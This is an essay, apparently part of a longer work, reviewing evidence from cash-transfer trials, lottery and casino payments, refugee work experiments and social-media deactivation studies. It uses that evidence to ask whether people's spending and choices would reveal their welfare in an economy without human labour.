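None of these countries has combined an income for everyone that doesn't depend on work, an economy that needs no human labour, and equal political rights. Norway's citizens have equal rights but live mainly on wages. Nauru had elections and, for a time, enough money for its citizens, but it relied on foreign miners. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens generously, but most of their residents are foreigners who have to work and can't vote.

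## Trials and natural experiments with income that is not earned

Norway, Kuwait and Nauru differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much resource income itself changed people's lives. Trials avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide who receives money. In natural experiments, an outside event, such as a prize draw or the opening of a casino, determines who receives it. Researchers can then compare recipients with similar people who received little or nothing. Much of the evidence comes from five cases.

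| Recipients | Payment | Duration | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents of Alaska | About $1,600 a year each, on average | Every year since 1982 | Similar states, or Alaskans who received more or less |
| Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians | About $4,000 a year per adult | Since the mid-1990s, with no end date | Neighbours outside the tribe |
| Swedish lottery winners | A large prize | Usually once | Similar players who won less |
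| 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | Three years, to October 2023 | 2,000 people who received $50 a month |
| Adults in rural Kenya | $22.50 a month, or $500 at once | 12 years, two years or once | Villages that received nothing |

### What people bought

OpenResearch, an American research organisation, studied the payments in Texas and Illinois. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group's. The largest increases were for housing, food and cars.

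After adjusting for purchases that people often leave out of surveys, Bartik and colleagues estimate that households spent 38 to 50 cents of each extra dollar on things they use up quickly and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods. Savings grew a little, but so did debts, and the households were hardly any wealthier after three years of payments.

Recipients of the money gave more to friends and relatives (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*). Parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*).

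The economist Lorenz Kueng used transaction records to study how Alaskans spent the state's Permanent Fund dividend. He reported in 2018 that they spent about a quarter of it on everyday goods and services within three months, and that richer households spent a larger share of it than poorer ones.

Kenyan villagers who received a basic income invested more, in a trial covering 14,474 households in 295 villages (J-PAL, *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*). *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after two years, villages with a basic income had more businesses than villages without one, and those businesses made more profit. Most of the growth was outside farming.

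A transfer does not always increase its recipients' spending. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues studied payments of roughly $500 a month to low-income households in Compton, California (*The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*). After eighteen months, recipients were spending $302 a month less than the comparison group, excluding major durable goods. Their income from other sources was $333 a month lower, although they did not work less overall.

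### How much less people worked

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Their partners cut their work by about as much. For every dollar of transfer, a household earned about 29 cents less, so its total income rose by about 71 cents. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. On average they did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in degrees or new businesses.

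If machines did all the work, losing this labour would not reduce output, and it would matter only whether people were glad to have the time.

David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings also fell modestly, by about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for someone who won $100,000. In Kenya, the total amount of work did not change, but people moved from working for others to working for themselves.

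Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it. Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, and part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people wanted to work less, but everyone's extra spending created jobs in local shops and services. Consistent with this, employment held up better in businesses that sell locally than in those that sell to the rest of the world. In an automated economy, machines would do the work created by the extra spending.

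*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 smaller schemes run by American cities and charities between 2017 and 2025, with an average of about 330 recipients each. Thirty of them were randomised trials that published results on employment, and in these the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Differences of that size easily arise by chance in small groups. The OpenResearch trial was much larger and paid more than most, so the modest reduction in work it found is the better estimate for payments of $1,000 a month.

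### Health in a rich country and in a poor one

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) tracked the health of people in the OpenResearch trial through surveys, blood tests and death records. Stress fell and access to food improved in the first year, but these gains later faded. Physical health did not measurably improve, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the usual differences between people.

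Recipients did get more treatment. They were 2.6 percentage points more likely to visit an emergency department in a given year, and they went to the dentist more. They drank alcohol more often but reported fewer occasions when drinking interfered with their responsibilities, though both differences could be due to chance.

Most other American trials have also found little effect on health. Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20, and the larger payments made almost no difference to the health of mothers or children. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, however, residents who won a lottery for payments of up to $400 a month during the pandemic made fewer visits to hospitals and emergency departments.

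Cash improved health far more in Kenya. In a separate programme, a charity gave one-off transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, found that 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday and hospital births rose by 45%. Women also worked 53% less around the time they gave birth, which Walker and colleagues count among the likely reasons more babies survived. American studies often treat a fall in work as a drawback of cash transfers.

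Each recipient in the OpenResearch trial received $36,000 over three years, 36 times as much as a Kenyan household received in this programme. We can therefore infer little about a payment's effect on health from its size unless we also know what people lacked before they received it.

### Why better health is a poor test of spending

The American participants were 30 years old on average, and many fatal illnesses take decades to develop, so three years is too short to see most of the effects of better food or less worry. We can learn almost nothing about mortality from the trial, because so few people died that the results are compatible with both a 79% fall and no change.

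Recipients also had other things to buy, and their spending on medical care, not counting insurance premiums, rose by about $20 a month, or about 2% of the extra money. A woman might use the money to move out of her sister's spare room and replace a car that often won't start. Those purchases may be worth more to her than a check-up, even though they won't lower her blood pressure.

Researchers may have expected too much of transfers because rich people are so much healthier than poor people. In the United States, men with the highest incomes can expect to live nearly 15 years longer than men with the lowest. But illness also makes people poor. Miller and colleagues cite a study that attributes about 40% of the growing gap in chronic disease between higher and lower earners to sicker workers ending up in worse-paid jobs. Another study found that a worker's rank within a firm predicts health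 much better than pay does. A transfer does not bring the status that people may get from a good job.

A government that wants people to be healthier has better options than giving them cash. Medicaid, the public insurer for Americans on low incomes, raises a person's use of medical care about seven times as much as the cash transfers did, at about half the cost. If production followed what the cash recipients bought, it would shift much more towards housing, food and cars than towards clinics.

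Miller and colleagues argue that the transfers may still have raised welfare, because recipients consumed more of what they valued most, "as revealed by their own choices". That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks only health matters, but it assumes that people's choices are good for them, which is part of what we want to find out. Evidence on how recipients felt about their lives is more useful here because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

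### Satisfaction with life

In the first year of the OpenResearch trial, recipients were happier and more satisfied than the comparison group. By the second year the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though this too could be chance. The gains faded on every measure of well-being, including satisfaction with living standards and with time for enjoyable things.

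This result counts most against the idea that purchases track welfare, because recipients were still spending more after they had stopped feeling better. They may have got used to a higher standard of living, but they had also taken on higher rents and debt payments, and they knew that the money would stop in October 2023. Relatives may also have asked for a growing share of it.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. This gives us reason to doubt that people always get used to money. Winners' satisfaction with their finances seems to account for much of the difference.

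The prizes had significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. According to SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the survey asked people how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 10, and in a separate question how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all". The money therefore looks more valuable if welfare means having the life one wants than if it means feeling good. Studies of other Swedish and British lottery winners have found no effect on overall health or mortality.

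The winners were richer than the OpenResearch participants and received a different kind of payment, so we can't be sure why the results differ. The most plausible reason is that a large prize provides more security. It can support a family for many years, whereas three years of monthly payments left the American households with almost no extra wealth. In July 2026 the OpenResearch team registered a plan to study participants after the payments ended (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), which may show whether any effects lasted.

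### Children who grew up with the money

The Eastern Cherokee in North Carolina began sharing their casino's profits while researchers were already tracking the mental health of local children. Each adult member received about $4,000 a year. Before the payments, the families' income averaged about $22,000 a year, according to Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter*. Children outside the tribe received nothing, and older Cherokee children spent less time at home with the extra income, so researchers could compare both groups with the younger Cherokee children.

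In *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households led their children to complete one more year of education by age 21 and made them 22% less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17. They think the likeliest reason is that parents became better at parenting, so the money seems to have changed how families lived, whatever they bought with it.

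Akee, Copeland and Simeonova (2024), in *Child Mental Health, Family Circumstance, and Long-Term Success*, followed the children until they were 30. Those who had grown up with the payments had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression and were better off financially. Fine and Gipsman (2022), in *Childhood cash supplementation program may improve outcomes into adulthood*, report that the benefits were greatest for families that received the most money for the longest time. This pattern suggests that the cash itself helped, although the casino also brought jobs to the area.

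In comparisons between tribes, the effect of cash is harder to separate from the effect of casinos. Where a tribe had agreed to pay out part of its casino revenue, mortality among Native American women was about 9% lower, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2024). But mortality also fell among non-member neighbours, who received no payments. They may have benefited from members' spending, or these areas may have been improving for other reasons.

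Payments to families with babies have had measurable effects in Alaska too. Children as well as adults receive the dividend, so larger families get more, and the amount changes from year to year. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian used this variation in *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*. About 20% of children were referred to child protection services by age three, and an extra $1,000 in the first few months of a child's life reduced the chance of a referral by two percentage points. They estimate that the extra money also reduced child deaths.

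Both programmes are permanent, and both benefited children without requiring their parents to prove need or good behaviour. The OpenResearch trial found no effect on the health of participants' children, but its payments lasted three years, and the Cherokee results took much longer to appear.

### Accidents after payday

Large payments can also do harm when they arrive. Alaska pays nearly everyone on the same day each autumn. Deaths there rose by 13% in the weeks after the payment between 2000 and 2006, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*. Tim Bruckner and colleagues found in 2011 that the Eastern Cherokee had more than twice as many accidental deaths as expected in months with large casino payments. They thought extra driving and heavier use of alcohol and drugs might explain the increase. Young members of the tribe also receive their childhood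 payments as a lump sum when they become adults.

Evans and Moore, in *The Short-Term Mortality Consequences of Income Receipt*, found that deaths also rise after American military personnel receive their regular wages, so the danger doesn't come from money being unearned. They found the same rise after pension payments and tax rebates. Any payday lets people go out and do more, and some of what they do is risky.

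A more recent Alaskan study, *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* (Steedle and colleagues), examined 36,556 serious injuries and 43,170 deaths between 2009 and 2019 and found no increase in the days after the dividend. The earlier Alaskan result covers different years, and the reason the two differ is unknown. If the earlier danger was real, paying people in smaller amounts or on different days would probably reduce it.

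### One large payment or many small ones

The Kenyan trial was designed to compare ways of paying people. After two years, all three groups of villages had received roughly the same amount per person. One group had received $500 all at once, another had received $540 in monthly payments that were about to end, and the third had received the same monthly payments but could expect ten more years of them. Banerjee and colleagues report that the lump sums helped local businesses at least as much as the long-term payments did, while the two-year payments helped noticeably less. Over the full 12 years, the long-term payments will total $3,240 per person, more than six times the lump sum.

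Many investments can't be made a little at a time. Suppose a market stall costs $400. Someone with $500 can open one immediately, but someone who saves a third of $22.50 a month needs nearly four and a half years. Poor Kenyans often can't borrow the rest of the money or save safely. A promise of ten more years of income makes it less risky to commit savings to a business, which may be why long-term payments did more than two-year ones.

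Frequent payments seem to work better for everyday needs. In the Compton trial, half the recipients received payments twice a month and half every three months, and the twice-monthly group had better access to food. The payment schedule made no other difference to the main outcomes.

Much of the advantage of a lump sum in Kenya came from what it helped people earn. If human labour no longer had a market, a stallholder would have to compete with machines, and a lump sum would lose that use. It could still pay for large purchases such as a house, and the Swedish results suggest that having a large sum in reserve is valuable in itself. But someone who spent or lost it would have no wages to fall back on. A steady income would be safer if it were large enough and people could trust it to continue.

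### What the payments did not change

The OpenResearch transfers totaled $12 million a year across 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago. No supermarket or landlord would have changed its plans because of them. Participants chose from shops and homes that served people with jobs, so the trial can't show what firms would offer if nearly all their customers lived on transfers.

The Kenyan programme that Walker and colleagues studied made much larger payments relative to the local economy, amounting to more than 15% of local GDP (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019). Local firms sold more, households that received nothing also gained, and prices barely rose. Each dollar transferred added about $2.70 to the local economy. This is encouraging evidence that supply can respond when poor people get money to spend. But the money came from outside the area, and the villages could buy goods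 from the rest of Kenya. An entire country that replaced wages with transfers would have to produce or import everything people bought.

Recipients also went on living among people who worked, and most worked themselves. They had colleagues, and friends with the same days off, and those who left a job could expect to find another. Everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, but it averages about $3,900 per household (Peck, 2023, *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*), which is far too little to live on. These studies therefore measure what extra money does for people who have, or could have, a job, not how people would fare if nobody had one.

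The governments involved also did not need the schemes to succeed. Donors paid for the trials, gamblers paid for the casino dividends and lottery prizes, and oil revenue funded the payments in Alaska. In each place, taxes or oil revenue would still have funded schools and courts if the payments had stopped. Public schemes after automation, such as those Trammell and Ho compare, would have to support both most people's spending and public services from the same source.

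Payments that depend on governments have a mixed record. Iran began paying everyone a monthly sum in 2010, when it abolished fuel subsidies. The payments were above subsistence level at first, but inflation quickly eroded them. Ontario started a basic income pilot in 2017, and a new government cancelled it in 2018. Alaska's dividend reached $2,072 in 2015. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget deficit, though most Alaskans had wages to make up the difference.

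## Studies that separate having a job from being paid

If wages ended and governments paid everyone a secure income instead, people could keep buying what they buy now. They might still lose things that came with the job, such as company, a routine or the knowledge that others relied on them. Market demand wouldn't reflect this loss unless people could buy something to make up for it. We can't estimate the size of the loss from the cash trials, because most recipients kept working and those who cut their hours chose to.

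Research on the question goes back to Marienthal, a small town south of Vienna whose only factory shut in 1930. According to Nathan Marcus, its 1,200 workers lost their jobs and almost three-quarters of the population came to depend on government support. Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the town to settle an argument about whether long unemployment makes people rebellious or apathetic. The researchers spent six months there and gathered records on 478 families, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

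In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found apathy among people who had been out of work for a long time, and argue that such people stop using even the few opportunities they have left. One woman longed to return to the factory, and "not only for the money". But she had lost her pay as well as her job, so her case can't show how she would have felt with a full replacement income.

Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure to the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, a social position and regular activity. In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 people in Germany, employees reported more structure, contact, purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers or retirees did. Even unskilled manual workers reported more of these than people without jobs. This fits Jahoda's theory, but people who already have busy, sociable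 lives may also find it easier to get and keep a job.

### Paid work and cash in a refugee camp

To separate a job from its pay, researchers have to give some people the money without the work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) did this with Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees have no legal right to work there, and only 11% of the 745 participants had worked in the previous month. On a standard questionnaire, 78% scored as depressed.

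The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. The work group recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing at four times of day. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid 150 taka a day, or 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the same survey. Hussam and colleagues estimate that 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

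The index of well-being combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. People in the work group were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Before the experiment, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were more severely depressed than those who had not. Work reduced the severity of depression by nearly as much as that difference.

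Unlike the other measures, life satisfaction rose significantly with cash as well as with work. So the case that money can't replace a job is stronger if welfare means feeling well than if it means being satisfied with one's life.

At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Between 66% and 70%, depending on the count, would work for nothing. About 55% preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, for answering a short survey. Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

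In effect, more than half of the workers paid 200 taka to work for a week. Revealed preference can therefore show the value of a job, but only where someone offers jobs on those terms. The refugees' food purchases would not have shown that value, because the work and cash groups spent their money in much the same way.

### Which part of the job helped

Hussam and colleagues tried to find out why work helped, though they could randomly vary only a few features of the job. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference, which is weak evidence that structure was not important. Workers had few extra conversations, and people who had been more idle beforehand did not benefit more, so neither company nor relief from boredom seems to explain the gains. A certificate that might have helped workers find another job had no effect.

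The best clue came from asking people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and somewhat lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. In a conservative community where men are expected to earn, a job may have made men feel needed by their families.

*The Household at Work* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment, with 2,513 married couples, which added a group who did the same work for no pay. Paid workers and cash recipients received 1,200 taka ($12) a week for six weeks. The table shows how much each treatment raised the well-being of the person who received it, in standard deviations.

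| Treatment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Cash alone | 0.02 | About 0.04 |
| Unpaid work | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Only the effects of paid work were clearly larger than zero. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people get the full benefit only if they do productive work and are paid for it. That may be right, but the estimates for cash and unpaid work add up to about half the effect of paid work, and the shortfall could be due to chance. If the two effects add together, a basic income and a voluntary job might together do as much good as a paid job.

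The tiny effect of unpaid work is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which most workers were willing to continue without pay. Those workers chose the unpaid week, whereas the unpaid group in the second experiment was assigned its task at random. The first group had also heard that charities would use the data to improve services, an explanation the second experiment dropped. These differences may account for the discrepancy, or the first group may have overestimated how much good another week would do them, in which case their willingness to work unpaid exaggerates the value of the work.

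### Unemployment and retirement in rich countries

In rich countries, people who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and the drop is larger than their loss of income can explain. They also don't get used to being unemployed, according to research reviewed in *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011). But a 2010 study by Knabe and others found that people who had been unemployed for a long time felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs. They were sadder during any given activity, but they spent more of the day on activities they enjoyed.

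This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the camps, where work improved mental health more than cash did but both raised life satisfaction. Unemployed Germans have far better benefits and leisure than refugees do, which may explain why long-term unemployment harmed their moods less. But it does not explain why they judged their lives so harshly.

Hetschko and colleagues suspected that unemployed people suffer because others expect them to have a job. To test this, they used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. When people who have been unemployed for years retire, they have as much free time as before and about as much money, but nobody expects them to work any more.

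The 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment rated their lives at 6.12 out of 10 on average in the year before retiring and 6.47 afterwards. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Retirement closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. Differences in health, income and education could account for much of the rest.

After adjusting for such differences, Hetschko and colleagues found that retirement raised the satisfaction of unemployed men by about 0.4 points more than that of men who retired from jobs. For women without earlier unemployment, the extra gain was close to zero. In a later summary, they say the larger gain for men supports their explanation. They also report that the gain was larger for people who did not choose when to retire, which makes it less likely that people retired because they were already feeling better.

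However, retirement changes where people's money comes from as well as what others expect of them. Many of the unemployed had been living on means-tested benefits, and a pension is more secure and comes with fewer conditions. The study adjusted for income and for whether people had been looking for work, but not for the relief of no longer having to prove that they deserved the money. An unconditional basic income might bring the same relief. Under either explanation, part of the harm of unemployment comes from how society treats people without jobs, so society could reduce that harm without creating any work.

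Other research in their review supports the role of expectations. In Britain, the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions with high unemployment, and studies in Australia, South Africa and Germany found similar results. The gap was also smaller in regions where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits, which suggests a weaker belief there that everyone ought to work.

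### When to support work that machines could do

If jobs are good for people, governments might pay to keep some jobs that machines could do more cheaply. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, argue that this makes sense only when the people making decisions about work ignore some of its benefits.

Suppose machines could run a library without staff. A librarian values a day of free time at $20, but a day at work gives her company and a sense of purpose worth $30, so she would come in without pay. If finding her something to do cost the library $8 a day, she could pay that herself and still be $2 better off than if she stayed home. She would still need an income from somewhere, but not a subsidy to work.

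A subsidy can help if she misjudges the benefit or if other people share in it. In a simplified form of Korinek and Juelfs's formula, the right subsidy is

s = e + (b − b̂)

where e is the benefit of her work to others, b is its true benefit to her apart from pay, and b̂ is the benefit she expects. If she expects $10 instead of $30, and the library's visitors enjoy her company by an amount worth $5, the subsidy should be 5 + (30 − 10), or $25 a day. Without it she would stay at home and be worse off. Employers can make the same kind of mistake, because a firm that automates a job has no reason to count what the neighbourhood loses.

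The subsidy can also be negative, because work can also do harm. Commuters slow one another down, and someone who works harder to gain status lowers the status of others. Some people mistakenly believe that work is essential to their happiness and would be happier at home with their families. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on the size of all these effects, so they would pay everyone an unconditional basic income, perhaps support jobs for those who want them during the transition, and look for better ways to provide company and purpose in the long run.

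They also cite a Gallup survey that found nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work, and suggest that such people would accept a payment smaller than their wages to quit. The evidence on unemployment gives some reason for doubt. People who are bored by their jobs can still be miserable without them, and may not find this out until they have taken the payment and left.

Expectations about work complicate the formula further. If unemployed people suffer partly because their neighbours have jobs, each job slightly harms people without one, and e is smaller than it appears. A government that subsidised unnecessary jobs for half the population could then make life worse for the other half.

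### Whether markets could sell what jobs provide

On an optimistic reading, markets could supply the purpose and companionship that people get from jobs. People already pay for choirs, courses and sports clubs, and firms could sell something similar to those who missed their jobs. The refugees who gave up 200 taka to keep working are evidence that such demand can exist even among very poor people. It would still depend on people having money to spend.

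Demand for work would also depend on experience, because people who had grown up without working might not know what to ask for. Hussam and colleagues asked workers what the job was worth to them only after they had done it for eight weeks, so that the workers would know what they were valuing.

On the other reading, a job is valuable because somebody needs the work done. A man could pay a firm $50 a week for a desk and some tasks, but he and his family would know that the firm needed his money and not his work. Public jobs in the Gulf may have a similar weakness when a ministry would run just as well without the official. Respect is hard to buy for the same reason, and when people can buy it, as with an expensive car, one person's gain in status is often another's loss.

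The camp experiments favour the second reading, at least for men, who felt more valuable to their families when they were given a job but not when they were given only cash. Unpaid work kept people just as busy as paid work but did little for them. But people can be needed without a labour market. Children need parents, and friends and elderly relatives need company that they may not want from a machine. A basic income would leave people more time for these relationships, although Jahoda's theory implies that many would see less of anyone outside their own circle.

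### What would happen to the norm

Hetschko and colleagues use a model in which a person's well-being comes partly from goods and leisure and partly from living up to what society expects of people like them. If nobody worked but people still believed that every healthy adult should, everyone would lose the second source of well-being. If the belief faded, this loss would disappear, and people would also have more free time.

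Results from regions with high unemployment suggest that the belief would weaken. But unemployment in those regions is a few percentage points higher than elsewhere, and most adults there still have jobs, so they are a poor guide to an economy where nobody does. In Marienthal, nearly everyone lost their livelihood at once and people still became resigned, though they were also poor and lived in a country where others worked.

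The camps provide stronger evidence that social expectations aren't the whole explanation. Hardly anyone there had a job, so being out of work was normal, yet paid work still improved people's well-being. About 95% of the women in the second experiment had never had paid work in Myanmar, and few people expected them to earn, but they benefited about as much as men did. Paid work helped them in some way that had little to do with meeting a norm. That benefit might matter less to people who, unlike the refugees, were free to travel, study and start projects of their own.

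Some beliefs about work can change quickly. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2026), in *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, returned to the couples 15 months later and offered one partner a week's paid work. Husbands whose wives had held the earlier job were about twice as likely to want their wives to take the new one as husbands who had held the earlier job themselves. The earlier job, which lasted six weeks, had changed husbands' views about who should work but not their views about whether anyone should.

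Korinek and Juelfs hope people can come to see the end of work as a retirement for humanity, well earned after centuries of labour. They note that believing they have earned their rest helps today's retirees. Most of the unemployed Germans who retired could believe this too, since an early pension for unemployment required at least 15 years in the public pension system. Korinek and Juelfs think it may take a new generation to feel at ease without work. That generation would have no careers to look back on, and none of these studies includes people who have never worked in a society where nobody else works either.

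## Experiments on whether choices show what is good for people

The refugees who gave up 200 taka to keep working chose something that had improved their mental health, but people don't always choose what improves their well-being. Social media is well suited to studying such cases because researchers can pay people to stop using it and then measure how they feel. Most of these apps are free, so demand for them shows up as hours of use, and advertisers supply the money.

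### Leaving social media

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In the weeks before the US presidential election, researchers randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The comparison group deactivated for only the first week.

Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that the longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small, since a gain of 0.060 would move a typical person past about two people in every hundred. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

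The Facebook result is still a problem for anyone who infers welfare from use. People kept using Facebook when they were free to leave, yet those whom the researchers paid to leave felt slightly better. But mood is only one account of welfare. A woman who follows her sick cousin's news on Facebook every day might feel worse for it and still be right to think it worthwhile.

### Using more than one planned

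People might keep using something that makes them feel worse because they find it hard to stop. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured how much of their social media use people would have avoided if they could. The 1,933 participants were American adults who had answered Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use.

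For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, so part of their earlier use had been habit.

Other participants received no payment for cutting back. They could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day and blocked the app once they reached it. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Someone who expected to follow her own plans would have no reason to pay for time limits.

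Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

Allcott and colleagues put the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. An excess of 48 minutes a day comes to about 17 hours over that period, so the average excess hour costs about 28 cents. The figure is low partly because the first few minutes beyond a person's plan are almost worth having. The total loss for all American users is about $20 billion a year, whereas they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and $300 billion of value a year. On these figures, people want social media, but less of it than they use.

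This way of measuring welfare also relies on choices, but gives priority to what people choose for tomorrow over what they choose in the moment. That is reasonable when the two conflict, but a plan can also be too strict, and the survey results give only modest support for favoring plans. The payments raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The time limits had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

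The participants were not typical Americans. When Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to resemble the US population, their estimate of the self-control problem grew. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. Short videos have become far more common since 2020.

Markets can help with problems like this, because people will pay for the remedy. A firm could sell time limits, and an AI delegate could enforce them. The company selling the advertising has less reason to offer limits that work. People without jobs would also have many more hours in which to exceed their plans, though this experiment did not compare people with and without work.

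### Products that users wish nobody had

A student with perfect self-control might still use an app she wished did not exist, because all her friends were on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call such a product a trap and describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that tested whether TikTok and Instagram are traps.

The researchers first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would need if every other participant at their university had received a similar offer. Finally, they asked students to choose between leaving things as they were and having all participants, including themselves, deactivate for four weeks.

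To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer and that one student from their university could really receive it. If she had said she would accept less than the offer, she would get the full amount. Asking for more than her true minimum could therefore never raise her payment, and might make her miss a deal she wanted.

| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
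|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student quits after the others have received an offer to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual way to value a free product is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Both apps look very valuable by this measure, which is shown in the first row. The measure in the last row implies that the average user would be better off without them. The same test gave a positive value for navigation apps such as Google Maps, so students were not just objecting to technology in general.

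*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a fuller account of the experiment, explains how both answers can be sincere. Let u(1, X) be the value of using an app when a fraction X of other people use it, and let u(0, X) be the value of going without it. Both are measured against a world where nobody has the app. A student uses a free app if u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X), and the payment she needs to quit alone is

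u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Earlier studies of social media usually assumed that u(0, X) was zero, meaning that other people's use did not affect those who stayed away. For TikTok, the payment is $55 and u(1, X), the value to a user of the app's existence, is −$24, so u(0, X) is about −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user loses $24 by being on it but would lose about $79 by being left out, so she uses it.

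The students' explanations support this reading. Among users who wished that they and their friends could all quit, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

The averages depend on who agreed to take part. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study, and the final sample had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Of the Instagram users who joined, 57% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused. Across both groups, the figure is a little under half. The answers about TikTok are less consistent. Although 60% of its users would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it, perhaps because some wanted only a temporary break.

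The evidence is therefore strong that many users are in a trap, but weaker that the average user is. Even so, it weakens McAllester's comparison between buying and voting. About nine in ten TikTok users in the sample would have needed money to leave the app on their own, so under that comparison their use counts as a vote for it. Yet most of the same people would have voted for a four-week shutdown of the app if given the chance.

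An AI delegate that served its owner perfectly would not solve this problem. It would keep her TikTok account open because she would be better off on the app as long as her friends were using it, and every other student's delegate would do the same. To get out, the students need a joint decision, such as a campus-wide rule, and a market that sells to individuals doesn't offer one.

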